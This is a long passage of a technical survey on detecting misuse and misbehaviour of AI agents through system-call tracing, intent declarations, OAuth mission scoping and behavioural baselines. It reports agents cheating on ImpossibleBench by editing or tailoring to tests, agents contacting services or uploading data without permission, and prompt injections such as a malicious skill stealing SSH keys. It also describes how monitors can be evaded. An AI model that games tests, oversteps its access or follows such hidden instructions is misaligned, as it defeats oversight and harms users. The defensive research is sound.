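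This was a single staged attack, and the paper gives no false-positive rate. The second model is also a risk, because the record it reads includes whatever the attacker wrote. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) notes that hostile text in a tool's output can mislead a model acting as judge.

AgentSpy runs the agent in its own small virtual machine and records the agent's system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file. It then uses fixed rules, with no language model, to flag four kinds of activity: reading secrets, changing files outside the agent's workspace, running untrusted programs or gaining privileges, and contacting hosts that aren't on a permitted list.

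Bühler and colleagues show how much an agent's own log can leave out. In their example, an attacker adds a step to a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. The step runs a script that supposedly refreshes a cache but also uploads the user's private SSH keys. The agent's log contains one successful command, while the system calls show curl opening the key file and connecting to an outside host. Logs can also leave out details of harmless work. In one case, a single line of code in an agent's log made 35 connections.

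The security test used five tasks, each run five times with a malicious skill and five times without the malicious instruction. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 malicious runs, and AgentSpy detected 14 of those attacks. It raised no alerts in the 32 runs where the agent did not carry out an attack. All four misses involved the same attack, which added an attacker-controlled address to a code project's settings. The change stayed inside the permitted workspace, and the agent never sent anything to the address, so no rule applied.

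Unexpected actions often have no attacker behind them. In a separate test, two of the researchers examined 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had succeeded. They found activity unrelated to the task in 16, and in eight of these an agent had contacted services the task didn't call for. System calls don't explain such behaviour. Bühler and colleagues recount that OpenAI disclosed a case in which one of its agents had uploaded data to a public site without permission, merely to get a web address it could cite. In a record of system calls this would look like theft, and only the model's messages could show the reason.

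#### What the monitoring costs in speed

AgentSight slowed Claude Code by an average of 2.9% on three programming jobs, with a range of 0.4% to 4.9%. Zheng and colleagues ran each job only three times with the tool and three times without it.

Bühler and colleagues made 12 comparisons, each between ten runs with monitoring and ten without, and found no significant slowdown. In eight of the 12, the monitored runs were faster, which monitoring can't cause. An agent's running time varies so much between runs that the test could detect only large effects. In one comparison the median was 32% longer with monitoring, and even that could have been chance. The overhead is probably tolerable for most companies, but neither study measured it precisely.

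#### Where the two tools would miss an agent

AgentSight reads traffic by attaching to common encryption libraries such as OpenSSL. A program with its own encryption code would need separate support, and an intruder could deliberately use one. The program's file and network activity would still be visible, but not the messages that explain it.

AgentSpy's setup suits testing a skill before employees use it, because the agent performs every action recorded under its account in that virtual machine. On a laptop, the agent shares an account with Alice's browser and editor, so telling its system calls from theirs would require tracing process lineage. Background jobs and remote-controlled applications cause breaks in that lineage.

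### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that runs under Alice's account can usually edit or delete any file she can, including its own log, and so can an intruder who controls the agent. The agent's machine should therefore send each log entry immediately to another system, using an account that can add entries but not change or remove them.

A log entry in protected central storage can still be false, because the agent's software may have reported reading one file when it read another. A company can reduce this risk by also recording actions where the agent can't influence the record, such as at the cloud service, the MCP server or the kernel. Security Risk Advisors prefers endpoint data for this reason, since an AI vendor's log comes from the product under investigation.

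An intruder with administrator rights can switch off kernel-level monitoring, just as they can switch off Agent Detector's scans. A central system should therefore raise an alert when a machine stops sending records but is still online.

Hardware may eventually help prove what software ran. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation* that AMD, Intel, Microsoft and two other organisations have developed a standard for verifiable evidence of what agents do while running. They handed it to the Linux Foundation in August 2026, so companies have had little time to try it. Like other forms of attestation, it would not show whose instructions the agent was following.

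### Storage and private prompts

Complete records take up a lot of space. Uber's detection system now handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day on 30,000 endpoints, according to SecurityBrief US.

Much of a log's size can come from repetition. An agent typically resends the whole conversation to the model at every step, so a log that stores each message to the model in full stores the early text many times. If a session has 50 steps and each adds 8,000 characters, the new text comes to 400,000 characters, but the logged messages total 8,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 10.2 million. At 200,000 such sessions a day, the log grows by about two terabytes a day instead of 80 gigabytes. A company can avoid the repetition by storing each piece of text once and referring to it by its fingerprint.

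The stored text is also sensitive because it can include customers' records, passwords the agent came across, and whatever employees typed. OpenTelemetry's conventions therefore leave it out by default. This protects privacy, but after an incident nobody can check what the agent had read.

According to Greptime, a company can put the text directly in the span, where everyone with access to the traces can read it, or store it elsewhere and put only a link in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for sensitive data, because the separate store can have its own access rules and deletion date. An analyst could then see that test-runner read a file for Alice, but would need approval to follow the link to her conversation.

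The deletion date has to allow for how late companies discover intrusions. Cloudflare learned of the Drift theft 11 days after the intruder first signed in, so text kept for 30 days would still have been available. But the intruder first entered Salesloft's systems about five months before using the tokens, and a 30-day limit would have erased any text from that time.

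## Having agents declare what they are about to do

A log can show that test-runner downloaded a list of failed payments, but the investigator still has to work out why. An intent declaration is a machine-readable statement of what an agent is about to do and why, made before an action or task. It gives the investigator a claim to check against the log. If test-runner declares that it will only read files and the endpoint records show that it changed one, the declaration was false, either by mistake or deliberately.

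Nobody has settled how agents should declare what they are about to do. In NIST's concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask, but do not answer, how an agent might convey its intent and how companies can have agents log that intent in a tamper-proof form.

Existing proposals put the declaration at one of three points:

| When | Who makes the statement | Example for test-runner |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The company or the agent's developer | Diagnoses failing payments tests; may read code, test results and tickets |
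| Start of a task | The agent or its user, with a person's approval | Find out why the refund test fails (PAY-812); read only; ends tonight |
| Each action | The agent | Reading the failed payments to see whether they share an error |

The statement an agent makes at each action is the most specific but also the easiest to fake, because a hijacked agent writes it itself.

### What the agent is for

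*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system that builds each agent's environment from a manifest, a structured list of what the agent needs for its work. The manifest covers the agent's identity and version, the data it may read, where it may write, which internet domains it may contact, its tools and models, and the steps that need a person's approval.

On an ordinary system, any program can ask to open a file, connect to an address or start another program, and the system then checks whether the program has permission. Under AgenticOS, an agent gets no function for connecting to a network unless its manifest declares network access. If it does, the agent gets narrow functions, such as one that fetches a document from a declared domain. The defender doesn't have to detect undeclared kinds of activity, because agents can't perform them.

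This would be a big change for coding agents, because AgenticOS has no general command shell. Developers would have to provide separate functions instead for running tests, applying patches and so on. Existing software wouldn't run unmodified, and every call would pass through several layers of checks. Zhao and colleagues describe a concept and report no measurements, so the size of the slowdown is unknown.

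A manifest can also be false. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an agent that claims to do data analysis but contains code that scans the network. No method can predict what every possible program will do, so a review before deployment can't rule this out. An agent can also steal data using only functions its manifest permits. For example, it might fetch an internal document, summarise it, save the summary and upload it. To catch this, the system would have to label sensitive data and follow the label from source to destination.

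A company can also judge an agent's actions against a statement of its purpose, without rebuilding the operating system. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, a Microsoft study (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026), calls this statement an Intent Profile. A language model writes it from company policy, the description of the agent's role, and the developer's settings. If these conflict, company policy takes priority, followed by the role description and then the developer's settings. The profile sets out the agent's purpose, permitted work, tools, data and prohibited behaviour. The agent doesn't help write the profile, so hidden text in a web page that the agent reads can't change it.

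Copty and colleagues sort requests into four classes:

- Benign requests fit the agent's purpose.
- Out-of-scope requests don't fit it but have no hostile aim.
- Abusive requests deliberately try to use the agent for something else.
- Malicious requests have an explicit attack as their goal.

The same text can belong to different classes depending on the agent. For example, a security agent may properly analyse a prompt injection that a travel-planning agent should never follow.

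In the main test, a language model classified 887 synthetic requests to 35 invented agents. Given only the request and its context, it reached an average F1 score of 43%. Adding the raw policies and settings raised this to 45%, while replacing them with the profile raised it to 79%. For out-of-scope requests, the score rose from 8% with the raw policies and settings to 76% with the profile. Most of that improvement came from requests that the model had previously accepted as benign.

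The raw documents contained the same facts, so the gain came from organising them. The size of the gain may not carry over to a real company, whose policies are longer and messier than the summaries in the test. The same model also appears to have vetted the test requests and written the profiles, so both may reflect the same interpretation of what counts as in scope.

A second test used AgentDojo, a simulated environment with email, travel, banking and chat agents. Attackers' instructions were hidden in what the agents read, and a program checked whether each attack achieved its goal. Of roughly 10,500 runs, 2,480 were successful attacks. Monitors scored each run. The table gives the results at a fixed alert threshold and the AUROC, which is the chance that a successful attack scores higher than a run without one.

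| Monitor | AUROC | Successful attacks caught | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the run only | 0.843 | 70.1% | 65.3% |
| With the agent's raw settings | 0.897 | 91.4% | 68.4% |
| With the Intent Profile | 0.949 | 93.3% | 75.9% |
| AlignmentCheck | 0.909 | 91.2% | 95.9% |

AlignmentCheck, an existing open-source monitor, compares the agent's actions with the user's request. It ranked runs less well overall than the profile monitor but raised far fewer false alarms at that threshold. The false-positive rates work out to about 9% for the profile monitor and 1% for AlignmentCheck. At 10,000 harmless sessions a day, 9% would mean 900 false alarms, so a company would need a stricter threshold. The rate on ordinary work could be quite different, though, because only 97 of the harmless runs had no attack in them, and nearly all the others contained attacks that had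 failed.

The two monitors also cover different cases. If an intruder takes over Alice's account and asks test-runner to export the customer list, AlignmentCheck does not flag the export, because the agent is doing what its user asked. The profile monitor could flag it as outside test-runner's purpose. AgentDojo contains no requests of this kind, so only the synthetic test covers them.

A profile takes little work to maintain, because the company needs a new one only when the agent's settings or policies change. Checking every interaction against the profile takes more work. Copty and colleagues expect a smaller, faster model to handle these checks but have not tested one.

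### What the current task is

The defender needs to know test-runner's task to judge whether it should be reading tickets today. A profile can't show this because it allows the agent to read tickets in general, as does an ordinary OAuth scope such as tickets.read.

Kasselman and colleagues use the term "mission" for the task given to an agent. They note that missions are usually expressed in natural language, but their draft does not cover how to translate them into permissions. Other OAuth documents cover parts of that translation.

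#### A request for one invoice

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a field called authorization_details, which lets a program ask for something much narrower than a scope. It has been an IETF standard since 2023. Suppose Ben in accounts asks an agent to pay a printer's invoice, and the company has defined a request type for this. The agent could send the following:

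```json
[{
  "type": "invoice_payment",
  "locations": ["https://payments.acme.example"],
  "actions": ["pay_once"],
  "invoice": "INV-2291",
  "payee": "Keller Print",
  "payee_account": "supplier-account-118",
  "amount_eur": "1240.00"
}]
```

The authorisation server asks Ben to approve these details and attaches them to the token. It must refuse a request with an unknown type, a missing required field or a field that the type doesn't define. The payments system then has to compare each payment with the token.

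If the agent later tries to pay a different account because of hidden text in the invoice, the payments system can refuse. The refusal is also a much better alarm than most, since an agent has no good reason to change the payee of an approved invoice. This protection fails if the agent took the original account number from a forged invoice, because the request then contains the forged number and Ben has to notice it. The payments system should therefore look up the account in the company's supplier records.

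The standard has no general way to decide whether one request is broader than another, because each service defines its own fields. Permission to write may include permission to read in one service but not in another. A detection product therefore needs the service's rules to determine whether a token exceeds what Ben approved.

#### Tasks that nobody can list in advance

Alice can't name every file test-runner will need to find out why a test fails. McGuinness (2026), in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, proposes approving such a task by its limits. This is an individual's draft, published in July, and works as follows:

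1. The agent submits the goal, the systems it needs, any limits and an end date.
2. The authorisation server turns these into specific permissions under the company's policy. It treats the submission as untrusted.
3. A person approves the permissions.
4. The server stores a record of the mission. Every token issued for it contains the mission's identifier and a fingerprint of the approved permissions.
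5. Once the mission expires or somebody revokes it, the server issues no more tokens for it.

In McGuinness's example, an agent has to reconcile a company's third-quarter invoices and post corrections below $500. The server turns this task into permission to read invoices issued from July to September and to write accounting entries of up to $500.

The approval screen must show these permissions as well as the goal, because a harmless-sounding goal can come with broad rights. The agent may also describe its purpose and what would count as success, but the server must not grant anything based on those descriptions.

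The mission identifier could serve as the task number that the common log formats lack. Missions would also help when sub-agents borrow the first agent's credentials. Under McGuinness's draft, a sub-agent gets a token tied to its own key, with only the permissions that the mission allows the first agent to pass on. In the invoice example, a sub-agent could read the invoices but not write entries.

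McGuinness acknowledges that, under the draft, the server doesn't check whether each action serves the task and doesn't control where information goes. A hijacked agent can still read anything the mission lets it read and copy it anywhere the mission lets it write. Revoking a mission doesn't undo completed actions, and a service that checks only the token will keep accepting a token already issued until it expires.

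Companies don't yet have an agreed design to adopt. *AAuth-Mission* (2026), an exploratory draft, proposes a different kind of mission, modelled on the military practice of giving a unit an objective and letting the unit choose how to achieve it.

#### Keeping the details unchanged

If Ben's payment passes through a fraud check, a ledger and a bank connection, a transaction token can carry the approved details between them. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) requires the program requesting a token to state the transaction's specific purpose. The token service decides what purpose to write into the token, and this can be narrower than the purpose requested. A separate field holds details that must stay the same throughout the transaction, such as the invoice, payee and amount.

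The token service signs all of this, so an intruder who controls the fraud check can't raise the amount without invalidating the signature. The token has its own transaction number and should last minutes at most. It protects the details only after the service issues it, so if the agent has already asked for the wrong payment, every program in the chain will receive the wrong details.

This proposal, by Tulshibagwale and colleagues, is further along than the mission drafts. By August, the OAuth working group had reached consensus on it and planned to submit the text to the IETF's steering group in December 2026.

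### A type and a reason for every command

The most detailed declarations come from the agent as it works. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding agent that must explain every shell command before running it. The harness, the program that passes the model's commands to the computer, rejects any command submitted without both a type and a reason of at least 20 characters.

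The model has to choose one of seven types:

| Type | What the agent claims to be doing | May it change files? |
|---|---|---|
| collect-info | Looking at something to understand it | No |
| test-hypothesis | Running an experiment to check a belief | No |
| verify | Repeating a known check on finished work | No |
| setup | Preparing the environment | Yes |
| change-state | Making a lasting change that is part of the job | Yes |
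| revert | Undoing an earlier change that proved wrong | Yes |
| cleanup | Removing temporary files that it created | Yes |

The harness compares the files in the agent's workspace before and after each command, and writes the declaration and the observed changes to a journal that the agent can't edit. It then applies fixed rules. If a command declared as read-only changed a file, the harness records a contradiction. If the command only looks like it could change a file, the harness records a warning, because such a command may change nothing, for example when it tries to delete a file that doesn't exist. The harness also marks any change to files the operator has protected, such as tests.

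For example, an agent that has to make a failing test pass might use sed, a text-editing command, to disable the failing line. If the agent declares the edit as a read-only experiment, the harness records a contradiction, a warning and a change to a protected file.

#### The experiment

Bobadilla and colleagues tested the system on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. An honest agent should report the faulty test, because the agent can pass it only by cheating. Two models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, each attempted 206 tasks. Of the 412 runs, 400 finished, and the agent cheated in 49 of those. It changed the tests in 16 runs and wrote code tailored to the faulty tests in the other 33.

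Two people then read the agent's reasons for the steps that carried out each cheat and judged whether those reasons disclosed the cheat. The raters did not know which model had written the reasons or what the harness had found.

| Model | Finished runs | Runs with cheating | Disclosed in the agent's reasons | Contradicted by the effects | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 197 | 18 | 14 | 1 | 4 |
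| Mistral Large 3 | 203 | 31 | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 400 | 49 | 44 | 3 | 5 |

The journal exposed 44 of the 49 cheating runs, or 90% (95% confidence interval 78% to 96%). In all 44, the agents disclosed the cheating in the reasons they gave. One agent wrote that it was replacing a formula with a table of expected values to pass the tests. The three runs in which declarations contradicted effects were among the 44, so comparing the two exposed no additional runs.

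That comparison had little chance of working here. All 33 agents that tailored their code did so with the harness's file-editing tool, which takes a reason but no type. The harness labels every such edit change-state, so the agent makes no claim that the effects could contradict. Bobadilla and colleagues suggest requiring a type for file edits too. I doubt this would have caught many of the 33, because an agent could truthfully declare that it was changing the code.

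In three of the five runs that were neither disclosed nor contradicted, the agent edited a test but gave a reason that only described the problem, such as "The test expecting 0 is incorrect." In the other two, it edited both a test and the code and gave a general reason.

#### What the 90% measures

The figure is not a detection rate, because the researchers already knew which runs involved cheating and looked up the steps responsible. An analyst would have to find those steps among all the others, in runs with a median of 8 commands and edits for Qwen and 16 for Mistral, and a maximum of 144. The study does not report a false-positive rate, which is how often the reasons given in honest runs sound suspicious. It also does not compare the results with those from an ordinary transcript, which might have revealed many of the same cheats.

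The result is encouraging for detecting agents that go wrong without an attacker. An agent that switches off security updates to avoid reboots may well record this in its journal, where a search could find it.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about a deliberate attacker, because nobody told the agents to hide anything. An attacker who knows about the declarations can add a line to the hidden prompt telling the agent to describe each step as routine checking. A careless attacker may forget to do this, and the agent might then truthfully declare that it is sending a file to an outside address, but nobody has tested how often this happens. If the attacker does make the agent lie, the defender can only compare the agent's declarations with the effects of its actions, a check that produced three contradictions in this experiment.

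EPISTEME would also miss the theft that defenders worry about most, copying a secret to another computer, because it detects effects by looking for changed files and copying changes none. This didn't matter in the experiment because the agents had no network access. On a connected machine, an agent could declare collect-info and upload Alice's SSH keys without changing any files. The harness would also need records of network connections, such as those AgentSight and AgentSpy collect.

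### Cost and vagueness

Declarations take time to write, check and approve. Writing them should take little time, since a 25-word reason for each of 16 steps adds 400 words to a run. Comparing every file before and after each command could take longer in a large code repository, but Bobadilla and colleagues give no timings.

The larger burden is likely to be the time people spend reading missions. If Alice starts 20 tasks a day and reads each mission for 30 seconds, that takes her ten minutes a day. McGuinness advises against missions for single requests, where ordinary OAuth is enough. A company could reserve them for longer tasks that involve payments, customer data or changes to live systems.

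Vague declarations are harder to deal with. A reason such as "checking the configuration for problems" meets EPISTEME's minimum length but fits almost any command. The types are also coarse. The agents declared 96% of their shell commands as read-only, so a false collect-info declaration would hardly stand out. Manifests are likely to grow vague for the same reason service accounts' permissions grew.

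Adding specific fields to a declaration helps more than lengthening the explanation. A payments system can check an invoice number, an account and an amount without interpreting free text. A company can also compare an agent's manifest with what the agent used over a month, and remove anything the agent didn't use.

Fixed rules should judge an agent's declaration wherever its fields allow it. A language model could judge whether a free-text reason is convincing, but a hijacked agent could write reasons that mislead the model.

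EPISTEME also has a stricter mode, in which a fixed rule refuses a command before it runs if the agent declared it read-only but its text contains an operation that could change files. Bobadilla and colleagues did not use this mode in the experiment. An agent could resubmit a refused command as change-state, but the record would then contain a more accurate claim.

### Why a false declaration can still be useful

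The most serious objection is that an intruder or a hijacked agent can declare whatever it likes. If a declaration had to be believed to be useful, this would be fatal. But a false declaration still has to fit a task that someone else authorised and effects that someone else recorded. Suppose hidden text in a test result hijacks test-runner while it works on PAY-812:

| What test-runner does | What it declares | What could expose it |
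|---|---|---|
| Disables a test | Read-only experiment | The comparison of files before and after |
| Sends the failed payments to an outside address | Reading the failed payments | The network record and the list of permitted domains |
| Reads tickets from 2023 | Looking for similar errors | The mission's date limits, if it has any |
| Copies customers' details into the bug report it was asked to write | Documenting the cause | Nothing, unless a system tracks where the data came from |

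The attacker can still do anything that fits the task and looks the same from outside, so a narrower task gives the attacker fewer options. "Investigate payments" would permit almost everything in the table, while "read this week's refund failures and write one report" would permit very little beyond the last row.

If an intruder uses test-runner's stolen credential outside the harness, those requests come without declarations. If the company requires a declaration for every action under that credential, a request without one should trigger an alert. This check works only for agents that have their own credentials.

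The check against an authorised task also assumes that the intruder didn't authorise it. Someone who controls Alice's account could submit a plausible mission, approve it as Alice and then have the agent carry it out with truthful declarations. McGuinness requires companies to set a minimum strength of sign-in for approving high-risk missions, such as those with irreversible actions. For the riskiest missions, the company could also require a colleague's approval, so an intruder would need to control two people's accounts.

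## Building a baseline for agents whose behaviour varies

Many agents declare nothing about their work, and some attacks fit the declared task, so a defender also needs to know whether an action is unusual for the agent that took it. A behavioural baseline can show this, but most of what it flags will be harmless, because agents do unusual things every day and attacks are rare.

### Why most alerts are false

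Suppose a company's agents produce 10 million events a day, and 10 of these are malicious. A detector that catches 90% of the malicious events and has a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones a day. An analyst would have to open about 1,100 alerts, on average, to find a true one.

In general, let b be the share of events that are malicious, d the share of those that the detector flags, and f its false-positive rate. The chance that an alert is genuine is then:

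P(malicious | alert) = b · d / (b · d + (1 − b) · f)

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied this formula to a small office whose computers log a million records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving ten records. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be genuine. At that rate, if it catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alerts are genuine. But if the false-positive rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% are genuine, even if the detector catches every intrusion.

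Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because computers would produce more and more records while intrusions would not increase as fast. Agents make it worse in the same way. In Canale's simulated company, making the fleet ten times larger halved the share of attacks that the pipelines could find while raising no more than ten false alarms a day.

Real attacks are also a small share of the alerts that AI tools and agents trigger in live companies. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), a security vendor's analysis of 16.9 million alerts, counted about 73,000 triggered by AI tools or agents. Roughly 15 of those (0.02%) were real attacks. Another 5.8% revealed a real weakness, such as a coding agent running with its safeguards disabled, and the rest were noise. These figures cover only alerts, so they don't show how much harmless activity triggered none.

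#### Judging whole sessions

A company can reduce false alerts by classifying whole sessions instead of single events, because the detector then makes fewer decisions. Suppose the 10 million events come from 20,000 sessions, and all 10 malicious events belong to one of them. With the same detection and false-positive rates, the detector would raise about 20 false alerts a day and an average of 0.9 true ones, few enough for one analyst to read.

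The same false-positive rate is harder to achieve for sessions, though, because an average session in this example contains 500 events. Suppose the detector flags a session whenever any event in it looks odd, and each harmless event has an independent 0.1% chance of looking odd. It would flag 39% of harmless sessions, or about 7,900 a day. The detector therefore has to weigh a session's events together.

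Waiting for a session to end also gives an intruder time to act. A few severe events, such as an agent gaining administrator rights, should raise an alert immediately.

### Scoring an action by surprise

One way to weigh events is by surprise, the negative logarithm of an action's probability:

surprise = −log₂ P(action)

With a base-2 logarithm, the unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. An action that occurs in half of all sessions scores 1 bit, and an action that occurs in 1 of every 1,024 sessions scores 10 bits.

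The score depends on which sessions the company uses for comparison. Suppose agents open a secrets store, a protected service that holds passwords and keys, in 2% of all sessions. Against that baseline, opening it scores 5.6 bits. But if the agents that run software releases account for nearly all of those sessions, and invoice agents open the store in only 0.01% of theirs, an invoice agent that opens it scores 13.3 bits when compared only with other invoice agents.

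The probability should therefore be conditional on the agent's role, its declared task and its version:

surprise = −log₂ P(action | role, task, version)

The task matters because test-runner has a reason to read customer tickets while it investigates a failing payments test, but not while it updates documentation. The version matters because an update may make a previously rare action common.

These conditions should come from records that the agent can't change. The role can come from the inventory, the version from the deployment system, and the task from an approved declaration. If a hijacked agent could label its own task, it could choose one that makes its next action look normal.

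#### Rare and malicious are different things

Surprise measures only how rare an action is in ordinary work. An invoice agent that writes a date in an unusual format might also score 13 bits, but that would hardly interest an analyst. The analyst also needs to know how common the action is in attacks.

Suppose one session in 20,000 is an attack, and half of all attacks open the secrets store. Among agents in general, opening the store is 25 times as common in attacks as in ordinary work, so about one in 800 sessions that open it is an attack. Among invoice agents, it is 5,000 times as common, so about one in five is an attack, and the alert becomes worth reading once the agent's role is taken into account. The weak point is the assumption about attacks, because few companies have seen enough attacks on agents to estimate such a figure.

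#### Adding scores together

Surprise is convenient because the scores of independent actions add up, so two such actions of 5 bits each score 10 bits together. But an agent's actions are seldom independent. An agent that has opened a secrets store will probably read a key next, so the model should score that second step given the first. Long sessions also accumulate more bits than short ones, so a session's total should be compared with those of sessions of similar length.

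Canale tested a simpler relative of surprise scoring on simulated people and ordinary services. Each signal has a score s, and the system discounts it by f, the number of times a day its rule fires:

w = s / (1 + f/10)

A rule that fires 90 times a day thus keeps only a tenth of its weight. The system then updates the risk r of the person, machine or service concerned:

r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Two signals that each weigh 0.5 produce a risk of 0.75, above the alert threshold of 0.7. The risk halves every six hours. This method found 49% of the attacks with a limit of ten false alarms a day. It discounts signals that are common across the company, so it doesn't account for actions that are common for one role and rare for another.

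### Whose behaviour to learn

A company can build a baseline for each agent, each role or each kind of task. A narrower baseline is more relevant but is built from less data.

Suppose a company has 50 invoice agents, each running five sessions a day. After 14 days it has 70 sessions from each agent and 3,500 from the role. Even if no agent has opened the secrets store, the true probability of this happening in a session may be above zero. A standard approximation puts the upper 95% limit at 3/n, where n is the number of sessions. That gives 4.3% for a single agent and 0.09% for the role, so the company can claim that opening the store would carry at least 4.5 bits of surprise based on the agent's own history and at least 10.2 bits based on the role's. To lower the limit to 0.01%, it would need about 30,000 sessions in which no agent opened the store.

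A new group can borrow from a wider one until it has enough data of its own:

p = (c + k · q) / (n + k)

Here c is the number of the group's sessions that contain the action, n is the group's total sessions, and q is the action's probability in the wider group. The company chooses k, the number of sessions the wider group's probability counts as. With k = 100 and q = 2%, a role with 200 sessions and no openings gets a probability of 0.67%, or 7.2 bits of surprise. After 20,000 sessions with two openings, the probability is 0.02%, or 12.3 bits. This weighting also avoids giving infinite surprise to an action nobody has seen yet.

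Individual tasks rarely repeat exactly, so a task baseline has to group them into broad types such as "diagnose a failing test". If the types are too broad, they add no information beyond the agent's role.

Keeping baselines at several levels, such as the individual agent and its role, helps. One invoice agent may deal with a foreign supplier through a system that no other agent uses, which is unusual for the role but normal for that agent, because it does so every week. If an attacker changes an instruction file that all 50 agents share, their behaviour will change together. Comparing each agent with its own past behaviour may then reveal the change even if comparing the agents with each other does not.

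*1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026) describes how Salesforce, whose Agentforce platform runs agents for other companies, reduces 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts. According to a wiki summary of the talk, under the same title, the system compares each session with baselines for the user, the agent and the customer's organisation. The speakers found that agent baselines gave far fewer false positives than user baselines alone, because an agent's logic constrains what it does. The summary doesn't give false positive rates for either.

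### Features that stay steady when the route changes

An agent may take different steps to reach the same result each time, so a baseline should mainly describe which systems the agent accessed and what it took or gained there.

| Feature | Normal for an invoice agent | Does it hold when the route changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Resources reached | Invoice system and supplier register | Yes, if the baseline counts systems and not single files |
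| Data sent out | A small payment file to the bank | Mostly, within one kind of task |
| Origin | One cloud account | Yes, unless the agent runs on a laptop that moves |
| New privileges | None | Yes |
| Order of commands | Looks up the supplier, then the invoice | Often not |
| Pace | 30 actions in two minutes | No |

The baseline needs to name the resources each agent uses, because the behavioural twins that Canale and Soulis built differ only in which service they contact. "Connected to the bank" is therefore a much stronger feature than "connected to an outside service".

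The amount of data an agent sends out varies less than the amount it reads, because even an agent that reads thousands of records for a report has little reason to send many of them outside the company. In Canale's simulation, the pipelines missed bulk thefts that appeared in a single log until Canale added a volume baseline for each account, table and hour. The baseline caught 29 of 39 such thefts.

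The order of tool calls is more useful for some agents than for others. Yagubyan's office agents called their tools in a fairly steady order, and an agent with a fixed workflow may do the same. A coding agent may run a test before reading the code one day and after reading it the next. Pace is even less useful than order, because it depends on how busy the model provider is and how often commands fail.

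Salesforce's team tried measuring the complexity of agents' database queries, expecting thieves to write complicated ones. This failed because the agents write their own queries, so the complexity mostly reflected the agent's design. Simple counts, such as how many calls an agent made and how often it touched sensitive data, worked better.

None of these features reveals an attack that stays within the agent's usual systems, volumes and privileges, such as copying customer details into a report the agent was supposed to write.

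### Testing a baseline of tool calls

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tests a baseline that allows for some variation in the order of an agent's tool calls. A company can record these calls at a gateway without seeing the agent's prompts or reasoning.

TraceAegis first works out from past runs which tools depend on others and which can run in either order. Suppose a clinic's agent reads a patient's symptoms and then consults the orthopaedic and psychiatric departments. It may consult either one first, so TraceAegis puts them on the same level and splits the run into two shorter sequences, one for each department. A language model then summarises the conditions under which each sequence normally occurs, for example that the agent refers patients to orthopaedics after they report knee or arm pain.

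TraceAegis flags a new run if it contains a sequence that no past run contained, or a step that doesn't fit the conditions. For example, a run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would fail the check on conditions, even though the agent has often called that department before.

The test set covered two agents, one for the clinic and one for company purchasing, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs each. Half the abnormal runs used new sequences, and half used familiar sequences in the wrong circumstances. The table shows the results with the two strongest models. The paper doesn't list false-positive rates, but they follow from its other scores, which imply 300 normal runs in each test.

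| Model and agent | Abnormal runs caught | F1 score | Normal runs flagged | Normal runs flagged by the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, clinic | 96% | 0.965 | 3% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3, purchasing | 93% | 0.932 | 7% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, clinic | 97% | 0.948 | 8% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, purchasing | 93% | 0.936 | 6% | 2% |

Without TraceAegis, the same models caught between 49% and 78% of the abnormal runs. With its baseline, they caught many more, but in three of the four cases they also flagged more normal runs.

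The F1 scores look excellent because half of the test runs were abnormal. In the company with 20,000 sessions and one attack a day, even the lowest of these false-positive rates would produce about 670 false alerts a day, and only about one alert in 700 would be genuine. Newer models may judge the conditions better, but they would have to cut false positives more than 30-fold to reach the 0.1% rate in the example.

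When the runs were not split into shorter sequences, DeepSeek's F1 score for the clinic fell from 0.965 to 0.756, because the model merged the conditions for several departments into one muddled rule.

Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on a technology company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities. The company's testers altered the agent's path in 140 runs, and TraceAegis flagged 132 of them. The paper gives no false-positive rate for this test. The agent had five stages in a fixed order, which suits TraceAegis well. TraceAegis would suit a coding agent much less, because a coding agent may do nearly all its work through a single tool, the shell.

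### Testing the operating system's records

A baseline can also use the operating system's records. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tested whether these records can reveal when a hijacked agent damages its own memory, instruction or configuration files. Such damage is hard to detect because an agent also updates some of these files in its ordinary work.

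The researchers ran an agent on Linux for coding, research, system operations and general assistance. They used 176 harmless runs to train the detectors that needed training, then tested all the detectors on 60 other harmless runs and 55 attack runs. In 35 of the attacks, hostile text led the agent to make the change. In the other 20, the researchers made the change directly under the agent's account.

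A test of attribution compared 21 attacks with 21 matching harmless runs. In all 42, the records identified the changed file and attributed the change to the agent, but they looked the same whether or not the change was part of an attack.

| Detector | What it flags | Attacks caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Changed files | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Events that match fixed rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
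| STIDE | New sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | Unusual links between processes and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Baseline for all work together | Unusual size or timing of writes | 19 of 23 | 10 of 60 |
| Baseline for each kind of work | Unusual size or timing of writes | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
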